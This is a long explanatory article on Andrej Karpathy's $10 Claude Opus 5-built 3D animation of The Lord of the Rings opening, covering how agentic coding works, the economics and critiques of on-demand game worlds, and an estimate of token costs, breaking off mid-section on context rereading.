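# Karpathy's $10 Lord of the Rings scene and the prospect of cheap game worlds made on demand

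## What Karpathy asked for and what Claude Opus 5 made

On 1 August 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted an animated 3D version of the opening of J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings*. Claude Opus 5, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, wrote the program that runs the animation. A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text, now including good program code. Karpathy gave the model one paragraph of the novel and a budget he put at about $10. The model worked for about two hours, and the animation runs in an ordinary web browser.

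He took the result as a hint that computers could one day make game worlds for individual people, on request and at almost no cost. Many viewers saw a crude cartoon of a famous book and doubted that anyone would want to spend time in such a world. Whether Karpathy is right depends partly on cost and partly on how a game differs from an animation.

### Karpathy and his employer

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015. He was director of AI at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, according to his website. There he led the computer vision team behind the Autopilot driving system, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start Eureka Labs, an education company. Outside the field he is best known for the term "vibe coding", which he used in February 2025 to mean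 describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it. Collins Dictionary made the term its Word of the Year.

In May 2026, Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which carries out the very large training runs that give Claude most of its knowledge and abilities. His job is to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Fortune (2026) traces that job to a March 2026 experiment in which he let a coding model change the training code of a small language model for two days without supervision. The coding model ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy took the same approach to the Tolkien scene, setting a goal and leaving the model to work on it alone.

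So Karpathy was trying out his employer's very new product. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews language models on his weblog, noted the release of Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days before Karpathy's post. Anthropic described it as close in ability to Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time, at half the price. (Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.) Karpathy's job gave him some reason to like what he saw. Anyone can check the animation by running the code he published, but outsiders can't tell whether he tried other books or prompts first. Most of the Opus 5 demonstrations from that week have the same problem. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks*, points out that nothing controls how many attempts each model gets.

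### The pelican on a bicycle

Karpathy presented the build as a step beyond a well-known, half-joking test. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture format in which the file is text listing shapes, positions and colours. The subject is deliberately absurd because, as The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* explains, a model is unlikely to have seen such a drawing in its training data and so has to work out where the feet go in relation to the pedals. An earlier version of the test appears in a 2023 Microsoft paper, *Sparks of AGI*, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. GPT-4 had trained only on text at that point, and *Sparks of AGI* took the unicorn as evidence that the model could reason about space.

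Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) quotes Karpathy as writing that "we're starting to leave the territory" of such tests. Most new models now draw a passable pelican, and choosing between two passable ones is largely a matter of taste.

Some viewers objected that models had never really passed the old test, and complained of pelicans with two beaks or with both legs on the near side of the bicycle. That objection soon became outdated. In September 2026 Willison tried Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, and found that it drew the frame correctly, with one leg on each side and both feet on the pedals. His only complaint was a misshapen helmet. The drawing took 41 seconds and cost 5.74 cents. Karpathy's build took about 175 times as long and, if it used its whole budget, cost about 175 times as much. Willison then asked the free version of Claude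 for a web page with a three-dimensional pelican on a bicycle, and called the result "a solid effort". He was still adding results from the flat pelican test to his collection in late November (Willison, 2026).

Nobody scores the pelican or the Tolkien scene against a fixed scale, and The Decoder reports that Karpathy regards his result as more of a "vibe check" than a hard benchmark.

### The request and the budget

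Karpathy supplied the opening paragraph, set a large token budget and asked for a rendering in Three.js, a free collection of ready-made code for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser. One viewer wanted to try the same prompt on other models but could not find its exact wording.

A token is the unit of text or image data that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Companies charge for their models by the token, with a higher price for tokens written than for tokens read. For example, in a price table that Willison published later in 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for short prompts. A token budget is the total number of tokens a model can read and write during a job. Karpathy set his at one million and gave the price as about $10.

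The $10 is the budget Karpathy stated, and he has not published the actual cost. The Decoder's article gives the model a budget of roughly $10, but the key points above it give roughly $10 as the cost of the whole project. The model's actual cost could well be lower, since a model may finish a job before it reaches its limit. The budget was for Claude tokens, so it also leaves out the cost of the sound, which came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells computer-generated voices and other audio.

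Opus 5 produced about 5,500 lines of code in about two hours, including any time it spent inspecting and repairing earlier work. Karpathy put the source code online, so other people can play the scene in their browsers and change it.

The post went up on Saturday 1 August in the United States, but some copies on news sites show 2 August.

### How a model turns a paragraph into a scene

The short sample program in the introduction to three.js defines a box that measures 0.2 units along each side, gives it a surface and adds it to a scene. A function then runs for every frame. It takes the time in milliseconds, sets the box's rotation about one axis to that time divided by 2,000 and its rotation about a second axis to the time divided by 1,000, and redraws the picture. Three.js measures angles in radians, and a full turn is about 6.28 radians, so the box turns once about the first axis every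 12.6 seconds and once about the second every 6.3 seconds. The browser computes each picture from this rule instead of playing a recording of a spinning box.

Larger scenes contain more objects, each combining a geometry (its shape) with a material (how its surface looks). Heckel's *Building a Vaporwave scene with Three.js* starts a landscape from a flat sheet, 1 unit wide and 2 units long, divided into a grid of 24 by 24 cells. A program can turn the sheet into hills by raising some corners of the grid and lowering others.

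Programmers call this approach procedural, meaning that code computes the shapes when the program runs. In most 3D work, developers instead take objects from libraries and load surface patterns from image files that an artist has made beforehand. According to Kobsik, the Opus 5 demonstrations use no such files. Code calculates the points and surfaces of each object, and shaders, small programs that compute colour and shading, produce the surface patterns. Everything can fit into a single web page. The approach suits a language model because the model can write each part of the scene, down to the bark of a tree, as text.

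It also means the model has to produce a great many numbers. Karpathy was struck that a language model can "place and orchestrate various polygon assets in (x,y,z) coordinates" at all. Polygon assets are objects whose surfaces are made of flat facets. In the coordinates, x usually stands for left and right, y for height and z for depth.

Take a hobbit's house in the shape of a dome with a radius of 3 units, centred on the point (0, 0, 0). Suppose that the model wants a window 1.5 units to the right of the middle and 1 unit above the ground. To sit exactly on the curved wall, the window needs a depth of

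$$z = \sqrt{3^2 - 1.5^2 - 1^2} \approx 2.4$$

If the code instead puts the window at a depth of 3, where the wall stands at the centre of the front, the window hangs 0.6 units out in the air. These measurements are made up for illustration, but one viewer of Karpathy's animation did complain of windows that float in front of the house.

Movement adds much more work because every moving object needs a rule for its position over time. The timing of these rules also has to match, so that a door is already open when someone walks through it.

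A model that wrote all 5,500 lines in one go would have to get these numbers right without ever seeing the outcome. Opus 5 worked as an agent, which means that it worked in a loop. Willison (2025) wrote of coding agents that are "really good at running tools in the loop", and here the tools were the browser and its screenshots. A build of this kind goes roughly like this:

1. The model reads the paragraph and settles on what the scene needs, such as a house, a hill and some neighbours.
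2. It writes code that constructs these objects and gives each one a position.
3. It writes further code that moves the objects, and usually the camera, as time passes.
4. It runs the program in a browser and takes a screenshot.
5. It examines the screenshot for mistakes, edits the code and runs the program again.

The model repeats the last two steps until the result passes its own check or the budget runs out. Each screenshot uses some of that budget because the model also reads images as tokens.

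InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026), a Ukrainian report that paraphrases most of Karpathy's post, includes his explanation that Opus 5 cannot take in video or a running game directly. The model relied on many screenshots instead, though a still picture can't show whether a movement looks right. The finished version still had a fair number of rough spots.

### What the animation shows

Karpathy called the result "kind of janky but fun", and viewers' descriptions support at least the "janky" part. The animation shows Bag End, the home of the hobbit Bilbo Baggins, as a turf-covered dome that several viewers recognised from Peter Jackson's films. Bilbo vanishes as if by magic and later reappears. Tolkien's narrator means only that Bilbo once left home unexpectedly and returned, although one viewer defended the vanishing as a fair joke on dry prose. Little cubes, perhaps meant as bees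 or butterflies, flutter around the scene, and a ring appears at the end.

Not all of this comes from the text that Karpathy supplied. The opening paragraph doesn't mention the ring or describe the house, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about the story. The disappearance first comes up in the second paragraph of the printed novel's opening chapter, so either Karpathy's excerpt ran a little longer than he said or the model added that too.

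The scene Opus 5 made is a 3D animation that viewers watch without changing anything. InternetUA calls it interactive, but the accounts of it mention nothing for a viewer to do while it plays. People can alter it by editing the source code. A game world would have to let a player move through it and act on it, for example by walking up to Bilbo's door and knocking, and it would need rules for what happens next.

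Opus 5 can write programs that respond to a player. Kobsik reports that in the same few days other people used it to make games, including a first-person shooter, a submarine game and a kart racer. Karpathy had not asked it for a game, but he went on to imagine one in which people could enter *The Lord of the Rings* as a character or a bystander, something like a *Grand Theft Auto* that exists for one player and then disappears.

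## The case that custom worlds become nearly free

Karpathy's case for personal game worlds starts from all the things that people never bother to make. Benzinga quotes him as writing that models open up projects "no one would ever do" because of the effort, and the Tolkien scene was his example. Hardly anyone would spend weeks writing code to animate one paragraph of a novel for their own amusement. Spelled out in steps, his argument runs like this:

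1. People have not built such worlds because the labour is too great for so small an audience, often a single person.
2. A language model has "all the stamina and patience in the world", so labour no longer limits what gets built.
3. The cost falls to a few dollars, and in time to almost nothing.
4. People will therefore order short-lived worlds for themselves and enter a story as its hero or as a minor character, as in a *Grand Theft Auto* set in Hobbiton, Bilbo's home village.

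Karpathy was less definite about the last step. InternetUA paraphrases him as saying that personal worlds could come next, and The Decoder reports only that he sees potential in them. Neither account mentions a date or a number of users. This section states his idea more firmly so that it can be tested.

The scene is direct evidence for the claims about patience and price, at least for animations. It doesn't show why people left such worlds unbuilt, and Karpathy bases that claim on general experience. The claim about what people will order is an extrapolation, because he didn't ask for a game and had no customers.

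### Why the audience had to be large

A paid project makes sense when the people who want the result would together pay more than it costs to make. If $N$ people would each pay $v$ on average, and the work costs $C$, the condition is

$$N \times v > C$$

Suppose a programmer finishes 100 lines of this kind of code a day and charges $400 a day (both figures are invented). The 5,500 lines of the Tolkien scene would take 55 working days and cost $22,000. At $10 a viewer, the programmer would need 2,200 viewers to break even. Peter Jackson's films could afford a far more detailed Bag End because millions of people paid to see them. A scene made for one person would have to be worth $22,000 to that person.

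Making programmers more productive doesn't solve this. Airbnb says AI lets one engineer handle work that used to need a team of 20, according to Benzinga. The same saving would cut the hypothetical bill to $1,100, which is still far too much for a small joke about hobbits. Karpathy's argument holds only if the work requires almost no paid human labor, as in the two hours when Opus 5 worked alone. If a scene costs $10 to make, it is worth making even if only one person would pay $11 for it.

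Some people do this sort of work unpaid because they enjoy it. Long before language models, an enthusiast redrew *Star Wars* as an animation made of typed characters, which anyone could watch over a text connection to a remote computer. But the labour deters most people, and Karpathy's forecast is about those who would like to have such a world and would not enjoy building it.

Even people who can build things leave most of their ideas unbuilt. In 2022, Willison tweeted a concept for a game about a raccoon heist, along with pictures. He had generated the concept with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the pictures with OpenAI's image generator. Four years later, on the tweet's anniversary in August 2026, he asked Claude Fable 5 to build the whole game from what the tweet contained, and he thought it did a pretty good job. His post about the experiment is about 3,500 words long and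 may well have taken him more time than the game did.

### What patience covers

A model can keep moving a window half a unit to the left and taking another screenshot for as long as it is left running. This part of Karpathy's claim about stamina is clearly right, and the scene is a fair demonstration of it. But repeated adjustment helps only with faults that show up in the model's screenshots, and jerky movement may not show up in them.

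The customer's work has to fall as well. Commissioning something from a person usually means explaining what you want, looking at drafts and explaining again. Karpathy supplied a paragraph and a short instruction. Kobsik says so little can be enough because the model supplies knowledge that the prompt leaves out. The prompts for that week's game demonstrations, for example, did not explain how a snowboard slides over snow or how wind moves through grass.

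This works best when the customer doesn't mind how the model fills the gaps. Opus 5 filled them with a Bag End much like the one in Jackson's films. A reader who wants Hobbiton as she imagined it at nine, before she saw any film, has to describe it in some detail and then correct the result. The more personal the world, the less of it the model can fill in correctly, and the more time she has to spend on it. I expect most people would accept the film version, so their cheap worlds wouldn't be very custom.

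### From watching a story to entering it

The $10 budget is good evidence of what an animation costs. A world that someone can enter needs more than an animation does, and how much more depends on who the player wants to be in it.

A version in which the player is a bystander is fairly close to what Opus 5 has already made. The story can run on a fixed schedule, as it does in the scene, while the player walks around and watches. The program has to add controls, solid walls and dialogue for the neighbours. Kobsik's list of games from the same week includes a clone of the building game *Minecraft* made from a single prompt, so the model could already produce basic movement and controls.

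Letting someone play the hero is much harder, because the story has to respond to whatever the player does. Suppose someone plays Frodo, the hobbit who inherits Bilbo's ring, and throws the ring into a pond. The program has to respond, and it also has to change every later scene that assumes he still has the ring. Ten choices with two outcomes each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories. Game designers usually limit this branching by steering different choices back to the same events. A model could instead write new scenes during play, but it would use tokens for as long as the person played, whereas Karpathy's scene can be watched again without using any.

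*Grand Theft Auto* is a demanding comparison because its players walk and drive freely around a city where traffic, pedestrians and police react to them. In *Rockstar's Rob Nelson explains how GTAVI became a living world*, Takahashi (2026) interviewed Rob Nelson of Rockstar North, the studio behind the series, who credits lessons from its past games for a world that felt alive. Karpathy's version would be short-lived and made for one player, so it could be much smaller and rougher, but it would still need to react to the player somewhat or it would feel static.

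### Software on a tap

In June 2026, about two months before the Tolkien scene, Karpathy made a similar argument about software in general. In a remark about Claude Fable 5 that Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap" and that he felt his own demand for it growing. Most of his examples were tools for work, such as dashboards, explanatory pages and a much larger set of tests for a program. He also listed "bespoke single-use apps", such as a private version of wandb, a service that machine-learning researchers use to track training runs, made to fit a single project.

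Karpathy explained his growing demand with the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a thing can rise when it gets cheaper to use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in *The Coal Question* (1865), where he argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would not save Britain's coal. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total use of coal rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron.

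It is no paradox that people order more software when it gets cheaper. The surprising case is the one where they also spend more on it in total, and that depends on how strongly they respond to the price. Suppose that the number of programs people order, $Q$, depends on the price $p$ as

$$Q = k\,p^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$, the elasticity, measures the strength of the response. Total spending is then

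$$p\,Q = k\,p^{1-\varepsilon}$$

and it rises as the price falls only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. Take a fall in price from $1,000 to $10. With an elasticity of 1.2, people order about 250 times as many programs and spend about 2.5 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.8 they still order about 40 times as many, but their spending drops by 60%.

Karpathy's forecast needs only the growth in orders. If spending grows too, a keen player could still spend a lot each year even if each world is very cheap, especially if lower prices lead people to ask for bigger scenes. The formula also assumes that people were buying some programs at the old price. Almost nobody was buying personal game worlds, so it matters more how many people value one at just above its new price, and we can't learn that from past sales.

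Karpathy's appetite for dashboards is weak evidence on that point. Dashboards save him time, so he can use nearly as many as he can think of, whereas a game world takes an evening to play, and cheaper tokens don't give people more free time. He also probably doesn't pay for all the tokens he uses, since he works at Anthropic.

### The comparison with nothing

The Tolkien scene looks poor next to a professional animator's work. One defender replied that the point was never to replace professionals, since nobody would think of hiring one to make a throwaway world for themselves. On this view, the fair comparison is with having no such world at all.

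Suppose, using the invented prices from earlier, that a beautiful Hobbiton costs $22,000 and a rough one costs $10. A reader who would get $200 worth of fun from the beautiful one will never order it. If the rough one would give her $12 worth of fun even with its floating windows, buying it leaves her $2 better off.

Small tools fit this argument well. One programmer in the discussion of Karpathy's post had thought for years about writing a manager for his film collection and a viewer for large tables of data. Claude and Qwen, a Chinese model, each gave him what he needed within a day. He had neither tool before, so almost any working version was a gain.

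Cheap plastic goods can win against better ones because every unit of the better product costs more to make. Entertainment fits this pattern less well. A good game costs a lot to make once but almost nothing to copy, so its publisher can sell it to millions of people for the price of a few custom scenes. A custom Hobbiton also competes for a reader's evening with the novel, the films and any games she already owns. The custom world therefore has to offer something that these can't. Karpathy's answer is that it can be about any story the player likes, with the player in it. That seems a bigger advantage for someone whose favourite book has no game than for a fan of *The Lord of the Rings*, who has plenty to choose from.

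### What would count as success

Because Karpathy set no date, the forecast can't fail on a particular day. It can still come true in a way that outsiders could recognise, if the following things happen together:

- People who can't program describe a story and get a game world, where they can move around, act and meet with a response.
- They pay a few dollars at public prices, including sound and any failed attempts.
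- Each world is made for the person who asked for it, and that person is its main or only player.
- Many of them come back and order another world after the novelty has worn off.

The last condition matters most, and view counts don't measure it. Millions of people might open a game because an AI made it, then close it after a minute. Figures on repeat orders and on hours spent in each world would be much better evidence. If people gathered in a few popular AI-made worlds, Karpathy would have been wrong about worlds made for one person, even though he was right about cheap production.

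The worlds would not have to match *Grand Theft Auto VI*, put any studio out of business, or appear instantly. A person could order one in the morning and play it at night.

Some enthusiasts may already be close to meeting the first condition. Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, reports that he made four games in a few weeks without looking at their code, and that he enjoyed playing them. But an experienced programmer's enjoyment is weak evidence that someone with no interest in AI would pay to spend a second evening playing in Hobbiton.

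## The case that the scene shows less than it seems

Some of Karpathy's critics think that one animation of a very famous book is little evidence of what Opus 5 can do. Others accept that models will soon make worlds for a few dollars each, but doubt that many of those worlds will be worth visiting.

### A story the model already knew

Few novels have been written about, drawn and filmed as much as *The Lord of the Rings*. A model trained on all this material can reproduce Bag End without having to imagine it. Opus 5 added a ring that the prompt didn't mention and made the house look like the one in the films, which suggests that it did this. One commenter thought Karpathy could have left out the paragraph and just asked for pictures of the novel's opening. Unlike a pelican on a bicycle, Hobbiton has a standard look, so a model can do well by copying the films.

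Commenters suggested testing the model on obscure or unreleased books instead, or at least on books that nobody has filmed. One gave Opus 5 the first page and a half of William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The model refused to use Gibson's exact words, on copyright grounds, but made a scene that the commenter found interesting. This is only a partial check, because *Neuromancer* is famous too. A cleaner test would be to change Tolkien's paragraph so that Bilbo lives in a brick tower by the sea, and see whether the model builds the tower or the turf dome.

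Recall of the films explains what Opus 5 built but not how it built it, since they don't come with a list of coordinates. One commenter assumed the house came from the films but was still puzzled that a model could get from them to the corners of a 3D shape.

Another commenter gave an example of the reasoning involved. Suppose that the camera is at $e = (-2, 3, 5)$ and points in the direction $d = (2, 1, -1)$. One object is at (4, 5, −8) and another at (6, 4, 3). To find which is nearer, work out how far ahead of the camera each point $p$ lies:

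$$\text{depth} = \frac{(p - e)\cdot d}{|d|}$$

The answers are about 11.0 for the first object and 7.8 for the second, so the second is nearer. Three.js does this arithmetic when it draws a frame, but the model has to predict the result when it writes the code, or Bilbo may end up hidden behind a hedge. A sceptic replied that human designers instead place things relative to one another, and that a model can write code that does the same. Even then, the model has to turn "beside the door" into a position that suits each object's size, and Tolkien's prose gives no sizes.

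So the scene is decent evidence that Opus 5 can construct a place but weak evidence that it can invent one. This matters most to customers who have made up their own stories.

### One run of a random process

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request produces a different scene each time. One commenter compared ranking models on single runs to calling one die better than another because it rolled a six. If one model makes a good scene in 60% of its runs and another in 40%, comparing one run of each puts the better model ahead only 36% of the time and the worse one ahead 16% of the time. The other 48% are ties.

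Karpathy wasn't ranking models, though, and one success shows that Opus 5 can produce such a scene, but not how often it would. If one attempt in five came out this well, five attempts would have a 67% chance of producing at least one scene worth posting. A customer who used the full $10 budget each time would spend $50 on average to get a scene as good as Karpathy's.

The obvious remedy is to test more subjects and run each one more than once. Gally's *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a website that Tom Gally paid for and Claude Fable 5.1 built, lists 30 unusual drawing requests, including an octopus operating a pipe organ. Fable 5.1's octopus took 3 minutes 22 seconds and cost $0.79, so the whole list would cost about $24 at that rate. Thirty scenes on Karpathy's budget would cost $300 and take about 60 hours to make, and someone would have to watch them all, which takes longer than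 glancing at drawings.

Cheap tests can become less informative over time, however. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) writes that he had been losing faith in his pelican test since July, because drawing a good pelican no longer predicted ability at other tasks as reliably as it had in 2025. He now learns most from comparing models of the same family, or one model at different levels of reasoning effort. His experience supports Karpathy's wish for a new test, but it also suggests that 3D scenes could stop being informative too, especially if companies train their models to make them.

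### What Anthropic may have trained for

One commenter suspected that Anthropic had already trained for Three.js and then asked people to show it off, because nearly all of the first-day demonstrations of the earlier model Fable used it. If he is right, the Tolkien scene is strong evidence of the model's skill with Three.js but very weak evidence of its other abilities, such as whether it could run a vending machine. According to Kobsik, Anthropic promises "much stronger visual outputs" from Opus 5 in its announcement. Special training could explain that, but so could a general improvement in the model.

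A more innocent explanation for all the Three.js is that the library is popular and its programs are easy to share. Other users reported good results in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and with shapes written directly in Python. Willison (2026) picked out an example from Anthropic's release post in which Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part in the design program FreeCAD from a drawing it could not view directly. It wrote its own software to extract the geometry from the drawing's pixels, then reconstructed the part.

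Anthropic chose that example, and a 3D-printing hobbyist got worse results. Anthropic's best models misjudged whether objects would fit on the printer and needed several attempts at a slotted tray. The skill therefore extends beyond Three.js but is uneven. Special training would seriously weaken the scene as a measure of general ability, but it would hardly affect the forecast about game worlds, since customers have no reason to mind if Anthropic trained its model to build exactly what they want.

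Some commenters also accused Karpathy of changing his opinions to suit his employer. He was less enthusiastic in October 2025, when, according to Willison, he called the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI "net unhelpful" for his nanochat project, although he thought agents were pretty good at routine code. But he ran his two-day experiment with an unsupervised coding model in March 2026, two months before he joined Anthropic. So he was trusting agents with much more before he had a job that rewarded it, and the agents had improved in the meantime.

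### Floating windows and the "vibe check"

The simplest complaint is that the scene looks bad, with windows that float. One critic thought nobody would pay $10 for such a scene once the novelty wore off.

A useful new test should start out hard, with awful results and plenty of room for improvement, so the scene's crude graphics count in its favour as a test. The early pelicans were awful too, and that made it easy to see which models were better. Differences between models are also easy to see in 3D scenes. Kobsik describes a user who asked Opus 5 for a car on a dirt road and got mud tracks, vegetation and layered lighting, where a year-old Claude model had produced flat blocks of colour. Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* reports that a later Anthropic model built its world from a 40-line prompt, and that the world takes up 96 KB and runs at 180 frames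 per second. Complaints about crude graphics will probably soon be out of date.

The complaint is much stronger against the scene as a product. The graphics may improve, but a buyer has to judge the world that $10 buys today.

Karpathy's test also has no scoring scale, and The Decoder calls demonstrations like his "vibe checks". The article's key points attribute that verdict to Karpathy, but its main text presents it as the writer's own judgement, which it most likely is. The phrase doesn't appear in Benzinga's quotations, the long paraphrase in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, or the Chinese outlet 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026). The Ukrainian and Chinese accounts both include his admission that the model can't watch video, so they weren't simply leaving out his caveats. There is therefore no good reason to think Karpathy had already conceded the point about measurement.

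### Carmack: better tools, better teams

John Carmack, the lead developer of the 1997 shooter *Quake II*, expects people to be able to make games from prompts, but he still expects teams to make the best ones. He said this in April 2025 while defending a Microsoft demonstration of a world model, a neural network that generates each video frame in response to the player's controls. Microsoft had trained the model to imitate *Quake II*. Push to Talk's *Can We Please Just Be Normal About AI* recounts the exchange, in which Carmack was replying to a poster who had attacked the demonstration as harmful to developers.

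In a longer statement that followed, reposted by Willison (2025), Carmack recalled that for his first games he had assembled machine code by hand and turned characters drawn on graph paper into numbers. Better software made that work "as irrelevant as chariot wheel maintenance", and he sees AI as a continuation of that progress. He expects it to help the best developers do even better work, let small teams get more done, and bring new kinds of people into making games. He wrote that people will eventually be able to get a game from a prompt, but that dedicated teams will still produce "far better exemplars of the medium". He left open whether the number of jobs would shrink, as in farming, or whether creative businesses of many sizes would flourish, as on social media.

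Carmack therefore agrees with Karpathy about what a prompt will be able to do. He doesn't explain in detail why teams should stay ahead, but one likely reason is that they can spend far more than other people on the same models. They can also take months to find out which parts of a game people enjoy, which someone who orders a world for one evening won't do.

Karpathy can reply that a private world only has to be good enough. But Carmack also expects the world to be "vastly wealthier" in content at any given price. The tools that make a private Hobbiton cheap will also let other people sell many better games, so the private world will have to compete with those as well as the games of 2026.

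Push to Talk, which is sympathetic to Carmack, argued in 2025 that high-quality work needed skilled people directing the tools, and that even heavy users of AI thought the tools weren't yet good enough for high-quality games. Its claim about skilled people has held up better than its claim about the tools, which is now dated. By October 2026, Willison had generated four games that he enjoyed.

*From Mammoth Motors to Cinematic Canvas* describes how Banagale used several models to animate film scenes, including the flying DeLorean from *Back to the Future*. He watched each version, took screenshots and pointed out whatever broke the illusion. When he noted that a character's head was showing through its hair from behind, he described only what he saw, and the model traced the fault to the order in which the program drew things as the camera moved. He also kept checking whether the action was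 clear and whether the staging matched the film. Apparently nobody did this for Karpathy's scene while the model worked, and its floating windows remained. A person who wants a better world for $10 may have to do this work themselves, unpaid.

### Nolan: things that someone put there

Felix Nolan argues that what matters in a big open world is that everything in it "was made by someone for a reason". This objection would apply to a generated world even if its graphics were perfect. In a TikTok video that Willison (2025) quotes, Nolan describes a space game that uses procedural generation and had "so much to explore and nothing to find". He kept finding the same cryolab and robot factory on different planets. The harvested organs he found in a chest of contraband would have been an intriguing hint of a story if he had believed a writer put them there, but he didn't, so they meant nothing to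 him.

The repetition he describes is typical of older software that scatters ready-made parts by rule. A language model can do better by choosing objects that fit the story, such as the ring in Karpathy's scene. But language models produce repetitive work too. One commenter had noticed that requests for a story about raccoons usually produce stolen food or a raid on the trash, and about half the time a character called Pip. Another tried it and got Pip raiding the trash. A defender pointed out that a human writer who lost all memory between requests would repeat himself too. That is a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't help a customer who orders many worlds and keeps getting the same elements.

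Bicking (2025), who built a text adventure around a language model, argues that for a game to feel authored, it has to make the player a promise and keep it. With a language model, he writes, "it is hard to distinguish intention from accident". In his example, the model mentions a mysterious sound behind a door. The sound has no source yet, because the model stores nothing beyond the history it receives with each request. It generates a source only once the player opens the door.

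Karpathy's approach avoids part of this problem because the model writes the whole program before anyone watches. It could put a badger behind the door and write a matching sound. But viewers still can't assume that what they see is deliberate, as they could with a human animator. When Bilbo vanishes in the Tolkien scene, some people see a dry joke and others think the model misread the text.

Perhaps the customer can be the person with a reason. If a woman asks for her grandmother's kitchen inside Bag End, that kitchen will mean more to her than anything a studio could put there. But she can't discover it, because she already knows it's there. She can discover only what the model added, and Nolan wouldn't care about those things. A friend could get round this by ordering the world for her as a present and hiding things in it.

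Nolan's rule is also too strict as a description of what players enjoy. *Minecraft* is one of the most popular games ever made, even though code generates its landscapes and nobody placed its hills for a reason. Its players bring their own purposes, mostly by building things. Nolan's argument is strongest for worlds where players expect a story, like the one in Karpathy's example of entering *The Lord of the Rings*.

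### What would settle it

Later builds can test these views against each other, because Karpathy and his critics should expect different answers to four questions.

- What does a world cost once it is large enough to play in? Karpathy needs the answer to stay near a few dollars. Carmack's view would survive either answer.
- Can a model make something that plays well, or only something that looks good in a video? One commenter who tried to refine a generated game found that each change broke something else, and was getting nowhere after a couple of weeks.
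- How long does the player wait? Two hours is tolerable for a world ordered in advance, but not for a scene that the model has to write during play. A finished game from a studio is ready at once.
- Do people want these worlds after the first look? A former game developer proposed counting the players who stay for more than 15 minutes, and knew of no AI-made game that had even one. For worlds with a single player each, the matching figure would be the share of buyers who stay that long.

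## What the ten dollars paid for

Knowing where the $10 for the animation went makes it easier to estimate what a playable world would cost. Karpathy published his budget but not the bill, so the breakdown below is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices, the two hours the model took and the length of the finished code.

### The simplest estimate

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens it reads (input) and $25 per million tokens it writes (output). *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), a guide Anthropic published eight days after Karpathy's post, uses the same prices, so they applied at the time of the build.

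Output costs five times as much as input because it keeps the hardware busy for longer. The model writes one token at a time and runs in full for each one. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that a 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

A million tokens therefore costs $5 if the model only reads and $25 if it only writes. To find the mix that costs $10, let $x$ be the share that the model wrote:

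$$5(1-x) + 25x = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.25$$

On this estimate, Opus 5 wrote 250,000 tokens for $6.25 and read 750,000 for $3.75. The calculation assumes the model used its whole budget, Karpathy's figure reflects list prices, and Anthropic gave no discount on text the model read more than once. The last assumption is almost certainly wrong, for reasons given below. Karpathy's figure was approximate, and each dollar above or below $10 raises or lowers the estimate of tokens written by 50,000.

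### Checking it against the clock

Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At that speed, 250,000 tokens take about 79 minutes. That leaves about 41 minutes of the two hours for reading, running the program and taking screenshots, so the estimate is at least possible.

The speed also limits how much a single agent could have cost. An agent that wrote without a pause for two hours would produce about 380,000 tokens. If the other 620,000 tokens of the budget were input, the total would be $12.60 before any discount, well below $25. Several agents writing at the same time could exceed that limit. Opus 5 can hand parts of a job to other agents in this way, and Anthropic says it does so more readily than earlier models.

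Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which is about 2.5 times as quick and costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a million tokens would cost $10 even if all of them were input, so Karpathy's figure fits the standard speed much better.

### The finished code was the cheap part

If a line of this code takes 10 to 15 tokens, the 5,500 lines come to 55,000 to 82,500 tokens, which cost about $1.40 to $2.10 to write. The range of tokens per line is a guess, and it has to allow for the fact that Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones did.

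Opus 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, so in principle it could have written the whole program at once, in 17 to 26 minutes. By these estimates, about $8 of the $10 paid for work that isn't in the finished file.

Some of that work was planning. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic charges for this "thinking" at the output price. A single request can use tens of thousands of thinking tokens, and 20,000 cost 50 cents. Repairs are cheap individually, but they add up. If the model writes 300 lines for a house, finds a fault in the screenshot and writes all 300 again, the second version costs about 9 cents.

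The model also has to read screenshots, error messages and parts of its own code, but new material like this seems unlikely to fill 750,000 tokens. If a screenshot takes 2,000 tokens (another assumption), that would be 375 screenshots, or one every 19 seconds for two hours. Opus 5 either left much of its budget unused or read the same text many times.

### Reading the same text again

Agents normally reread the conversation as they work. Whenever the model calls a tool, for example to take a screenshot, the software around it fetches the result, adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. By the 50th round, the request contains everything from the first 49.

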